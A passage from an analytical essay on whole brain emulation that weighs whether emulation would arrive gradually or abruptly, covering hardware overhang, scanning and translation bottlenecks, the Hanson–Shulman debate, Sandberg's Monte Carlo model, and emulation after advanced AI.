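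Byrnes's argument is the best case for the original contrast. If he is right, AI built from scratch would make the sudden leap that emulation was supposed to avoid. But brain research would also be more dangerous. Byrnes expects that once people understand in outline how the brain thinks, they will quickly find the details they need to build a brain-like AI in the 100,000 neuroscience papers already written. An emulation project would also give them detailed maps of the brain's wiring. In 2025 he guessed that the new method was 5 to 25 years away, so to come first, emulation would have to work by some time between 2030 and 2050, without helping anyone find the method sooner.

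## Whether emulation itself would arrive gradually

Emulation could also arrive abruptly, although the argument for it contrasts a gentle start at human level with a leap by AI. How abruptly the first emulation arrives depends largely on which of scanning, translation and computing power is ready last, because the other two keep improving in the meantime.

### If computing power comes last

Hanson (2008), in *Emulations Go Foom*, thought that once a project had a sane and cooperative emulation, the project's main task would be to make the emulation cheaper. In a companion essay, the economist James Miller guessed that the first emulation would also be slow, perhaps taking ten seconds for one second of human thinking.

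If Miller is right and computing power per dollar doubles every two years, then after t years the same budget buys an emulation that runs at 0.1 × 2^(t/2) times human speed. It reaches human speed after about 6.6 years. The table shows how that changes if software also improves or spending rises. The figures are illustrative and assume the program can use extra processors.

| What changes after the first success | Time to human speed | Time to 100 times human speed |
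|---|---|---|
| Chips improve | 6.6 years | 20 years |
| Chips improve, and software efficiency doubles every year | 2.2 years | 6.6 years |
| Chips improve, and spending rises tenfold at once | none | 13 years |

The first row describes the gentle takeoff that advocates of emulation have in mind. It requires the first project to have spent nearly as much as anyone would be willing to spend, which seems unlikely. Miller expected governments to spend trillions of dollars on the technology once it was clear that cheap emulations were coming, and to take large safety risks to win.

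Still, people would have a lot of warning. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*. If computing needs rise in proportion, a project with a fixed budget would need about 11 doublings in computing power per dollar, or 22 years, to go from emulating a mouse to emulating a person. Even a hundredfold increase in spending would leave a gap of about nine years.

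### If scanning or translation comes last

Suppose computers became powerful enough to run an emulation twenty years before anyone could translate a scan. If computing power doubled every two years, the project would by then have about a thousand times what it needed for one emulation. Once it succeeded, it could almost immediately run a thousand copies at human speed or, if the model could be split across enough processors, one mind at a thousand times human speed.

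Many copies seem more likely than one very fast mind, at least on present AI chips. The memo estimates a limit of about five times human speed, at which the same hardware would run 200 emulations. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, reports Hanson's suggestion that emulations might generally think about a thousand times faster than people. That speed would probably require computers designed for the purpose.

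The time between the first mouse emulation and the first human one could also be much shorter if the missing piece was an understanding of how neurons work and most of what researchers learned from mice applied to people. They would then only need to scan a human brain and check the emulation. If they had already scanned a human brain, they might need only weeks.

Whether scanning or translation comes last affects whose brains are emulated. If scanning comes last, the thousand copies may all be of one or two people, since each scan is expensive. If translation comes last, laboratories may already have scanned many brains and could start emulating them all at once. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively suggested that it would be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understood them, because the initial population of emulations would be larger. This is in tension with their main finding,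 that emulation is safer if it comes while processors are still slow, because having scans ready before anyone can translate them could lead to a long wait and a large hardware overhang.

Eckersley and Sandberg also thought that much would depend on computer security. If owners can keep control of their machines, a project can use only the hardware it can buy or rent, but if computing time is easy to steal, it can also use any badly defended data centre. They thought emulation would be more likely to destabilize world politics in the second case.

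### What the first project could do with its emulations

Hanson expected competition to keep the first project from dominating the technology. He thought dozens of groups would try once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Most would fail within a decade, and the winner would probably be no more than about a year ahead. The winner would find savings of several orders of magnitude fairly easily, but further savings would be hard. Customers and regulators might take months or years to accept the product.

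Shulman replied the same day, in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, that the first project to run emulations for less than the cost of human wages would set them to work on improving emulation. He let s be the knowledge the project has built up, in researcher-years, h its hardware, and e the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

ds/dt = h × e(s)

where e rises with s, because better designs need less hardware. In this equation, ten times the hardware takes the project through the same series of improvements in a tenth of the time. No level is skipped, but with enough chips the whole series could fit into a few weeks.

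To see how much hardware matters, suppose a thousand people worked for ten years to build the first emulation, which is 10,000 researcher-years. The table shows how long emulations running at human speed would take to do that much work again, ignoring any gains in efficiency. The first two rows use the memo's projection of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026.

| Emulated researchers | Time to repeat the original 10,000 researcher-years |
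|---|---|
| 20 (1% of the world's AI chips) | 500 years |
| 2,000 (all of them) | 5 years |
| 1 million | under 4 days |

With 20 emulations, the project would still depend on its human staff, and Hanson's account would be about right. With a million, Shulman's account seems closer. Even then, the project could not make ten years' progress in four days, because researchers have to test each shortcut by running an emulation, which takes time and uses the same chips.

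Hanson objected that a company with an advantage in making emulations doesn't automatically have an advantage in making cheaper ones. If it uses its emulations for research, it gives up the money it could have earned by renting them out, so the research isn't really cheap. Shulman answered that a company with sole knowledge of a working design would get a far higher return on research than its rivals, and would lose that advantage if it sold the design. He also thought no government that understood the stakes would leave such a company in private hands. Hanson's point is sound once emulations are on the market, but the dangerous period would be before then.

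Yudkowsky doubted that efficiency gains would come easily, because he thought anyone who could make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without driving it insane would understand it well enough to make it smarter. Hanson replied that the first emulation would probably be far more detailed than necessary. The memo's accounting partly supports Hanson. In a simple simulation, more than 99.9% of synapse updates are for synapses where nothing happened. Two changes would speed up the simulation without requiring any understanding of thought. Updating a synapse only when a signal arrives would make the whole simulation 10 to 50 times faster, and less precise arithmetic would double that speedup.

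But engineers can make savings of this kind before the first emulation runs, and the memo's estimate of the chips an emulation needs already includes them. The more of the easy savings they find in advance, the less likely the sudden drop in recalcitrance that Bostrom expected just after the first success.

### Estimating which piece comes last

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to put probabilities on the different orders. His program generated 100,000 possible futures. In each it drew at random the level of detail an emulation needs, a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, a future path for computer prices, and dates for success in scanning and neuroscience. Emulation arrives when the last requirement is met:

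T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

He ran the model with two sets of data on past computer prices, fitting curves that eventually level off, and then with prices that keep falling exponentially.

| Computer prices | Hardware last | Scanning last | Neuroscience last | Median arrival, if emulation ever arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling off, main data | 56% | 8% | 35% | 2064 |
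| Levelling off, older data | 32% | 17% | 51% | 2059 |
| Exponential | most cases | few | few | 2115 |

Sandberg expected plenty of warning if hardware was the last requirement for emulation to be met, because people would see emulations of small animals first. If neuroscience came last, a breakthrough could come suddenly, perhaps after so long without visible progress that nobody was watching the field.

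Sandberg also estimated how many emulations $1 million could run when emulation first arrives. If hardware is the last requirement met, the number is between a thousandth and one. If scanning or neuroscience is last, the number is most often below a thousand, but in some futures it reaches billions or more. He wasn't sure how seriously to take those extremes, which mostly occur when the brain turns out to be unexpectedly simple. Even some hardware-limited cases are not gentle, because if a $1 million project succeeds, somebody with $10 billion can run 10,000 copies.

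In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, Hanson mainly objected that the model made the cost of computing reach an absolute floor too early. Sandberg's exponential version has no floor, but progress is slower over the next few decades, so hardware usually comes last. He noted that a faster exponential would make scanning and neuroscience more important. He said the model was in many ways just a combination of his own guesses, so the percentages are most useful for showing how much depends on the price of computing.

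More recent figures suggest that computing power will not be the last required technology to arrive. At the memo's central estimate of 20,000 H100s, rented at $2 an hour each, an emulation would cost $40,000 an hour. Miller thought a thousand hours might be enough to prove that an emulation worked. That would cost $40 million, and a full year would cost about $350 million. Both amounts are within Sandberg's range of budgets, so on these figures a well-funded project could already afford the computing, while scanning and translation are still far from ready.

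This conclusion depends on how much detail an emulation needs. The memo assumes fairly realistic neurons, each divided into five compartments. If an emulation had to track individual proteins, it would need enormously more computing power, and hardware could easily be the last obstacle after all.

Eth thinks the missing technology is a way to observe a living brain at work. Much of the brain's information processing happens inside cells and synapses, and involves around 10 common neurotransmitters and 200 less common chemicals that modify their effects. Electron microscopes can show a synapse's structure but not its activity, because the brain has to be dead. Eth therefore argues that emulation is unlikely without huge numbers of nanoscale probes that could record inside living tissue. Sandberg and Bostrom had proposed combining scans with experiments on neurons in a dish, but Eth doubts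 that neurons behave the same way there.

Eth also expects emulations to improve much more slowly than AI built from scratch, because brains are messy and hard to modify. But if Eth is right about the probes, computers will keep getting better while people develop the probes. The first project could then run an enormous number of emulations, even if each one is slow to become smarter. Eth recognizes that a hardware overhang could make the arrival of human-level machines more disruptive, but doesn't apply this to the wait for probes.

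### What the worm and the fly suggest

Small animals provide a test of which piece comes last, and in both the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly, the missing piece is translation. Researchers have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm for nearly four decades, and computers have long been powerful enough to simulate so small a nervous system. Yet the best current model, BAAIWorm, reproduces basic movements but can't learn and doesn't copy any individual worm. Researchers now have complete wiring maps of the fruit fly too, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that a single graphics processor can simulate an insect-sized nervous system, but nobody has faithfully emulated a fly either.

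The human case is less advanced in every respect. The memo estimates that scanning a human brain with current electron microscopes would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost roughly $100 billion. A newer method swells the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve the synapses. Using it with faster optics might reduce this to 16,000 microscope-years and $4 billion, but nobody has yet combined them. People would also have to correct the software's tracing of each neuron. Experts spent 3.5 hours per neuron on one sample of human cortex. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours, although AI is quickly reducing the work.

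These are large engineering problems, but people know what solving them would involve. Translation is harder to plan. Zanichelli and colleagues expect researchers to map the wiring of ever larger brains while recordings of individual cells in those brains remain limited for the foreseeable future. Researchers would then have to work out how a neuron behaves from its structure and chemistry, which nobody can yet do. They also rarely have both a wiring map and recordings from the same animal.

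Salamon likewise thought computational neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck. If so, the world will probably have a lot of spare computing power when emulation works. The memo's figures imply that even if the world's stock of AI chips doubled only every four years after 2027, it could run 160,000 emulations by 2047.

Carboncopies is trying to make progress in translation easier to see. In its Brain Emulation Challenge, researchers receive data from artificial brains whose workings the organizers already know, and try to reconstruct those brains. A series of such tests could warn people of a breakthrough even if no emulation of a real brain worked yet.

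### An emulation that works for a minute

Grace compared emulation to picking a lock, where people gain nothing until the door opens. But the difficulties with translation suggest that emulation might arrive gradually.

A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds, but synapses, the connections between neurons, strengthen and weaken over minutes and hours, and new ones form over days. Scientists understand the fast processes fairly well but the slow ones poorly, partly because the microscopes that can resolve a synapse destroy it, so nobody can watch the same one from day to day. Most existing models leave out the slow changes.

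The memo suggests that a human emulation without rules for how synapses change might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not learn or form new memories. If the rules were slightly wrong, it might last longer but slowly drift away from the original person, as if drugged. At worst, the result would be somebody "effectively drunk or insane".

The claim that an emulation starts at human level is true only if the emulation fully succeeds. The first emulations might behave normally for only a minute, and later ones for an hour, then a week, much as the time horizons METR measures for language models have lengthened. Researchers would then have weaker versions to study, and the public would have some warning. The first useful emulation might be one that its owner restarts every few minutes, which would be enough for some kinds of work.

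This makes a sudden arrival less likely, but it doesn't remove the overhang. If the last improvement lengthened reliable behaviour from an hour to a year, the owner could install it in every copy at once. Faults that appear only after months would also be the hardest to find, because each test would have to run that long. Running the emulation faster would help, but at five times human speed, a year of its life would still take about ten weeks.

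There is also no scientific consensus on when an emulation is "good enough," according to an expert quoted by the McGovern Institute at MIT. An owner with a profitable product could therefore declare success long before critics would accept it.

### Emulation after AI

Hanson's 2008 scenario assumed that no other kind of machine intelligence existed, which no longer looks realistic. The memo quotes an estimate that Maximilian Schons, one of the researchers behind the 2025 report, gave in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. If somebody first emulates a brain of under a million neurons, he would guess that a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He thought the human date could be 20 to 50 years out. In many current forecasts, AI surpasses human experts well before then.

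Strong AI could make emulation arrive much sooner, but some of the work is physical. The memo estimates how long each step would take if superintelligent AI did the thinking.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Learning how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months |
| Scanning, emulating and testing at least one mouse | 2–4 months |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months |

Most of these steps have to happen in sequence, because neurons take months to mature in the laboratory and a failed human scan destroys the brain. According to the memo, six months is very optimistic and more than a year is more realistic. It says even a superintelligence probably wouldn't find a fundamentally better way to scan, since any method has to extract petabytes of detail from a whole brain.

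Scanning a human brain would be hard to hide. A one-year scan would need around 16,000 microscopes and more than a thousand laboratory workers, or robots to replace them. A three-month scan would need four times as many. People could therefore have some warning of the first human emulation even if AI solved the scientific problems suddenly.

By the time emulation arrived, AI would already be using the world's many data centres. Emulations would have to compete with it for chips, so the overhang would be smaller than if those data centres were idle. Each emulation would use as many chips as more than a thousand copies of a leading language model. At up to five times human speed, an hour of an emulated person's work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior human professional, so few chip owners would have a commercial reason to run one. If emulations received 1% of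 the chip stock projected for 2027, there would be 50 of them.

If emulation came after AI, it would probably have a gentle takeoff because hardly anyone would want to pay for it. But by then the more dangerous transition, the one to AI, would already be under way or over.

Salamon mentioned that developers could avoid this by using a partly capable, partly controlled AI to build emulations, which would then help design more advanced AI. Developers would have to stop improving AI while the emulations were being built, and according to the memo, emulation has no useful role during the transition without such a global moratorium. Suppose building emulations takes 12 months and the moratorium has a constant risk of collapse, so that it lasts m months on average. The chance that it lasts long enough is then e^(−12/m).

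| Average length of the moratorium | Chance that it lasts 12 months |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 37% |
| 2 years | 61% |
| 5 years | 82% |

A moratorium could also bring back the overhang if it left data centres idle, because those chips would be available when the first emulation began to work. The 2027 stock of chips would run 5,000 emulations at the memo's central estimate. If the AI that helped build the emulations also made them 300 times more efficient, the same chips could run 1.5 million. A government that wanted emulation to arrive gradually would have to limit the chips available to emulations as well as to AI.
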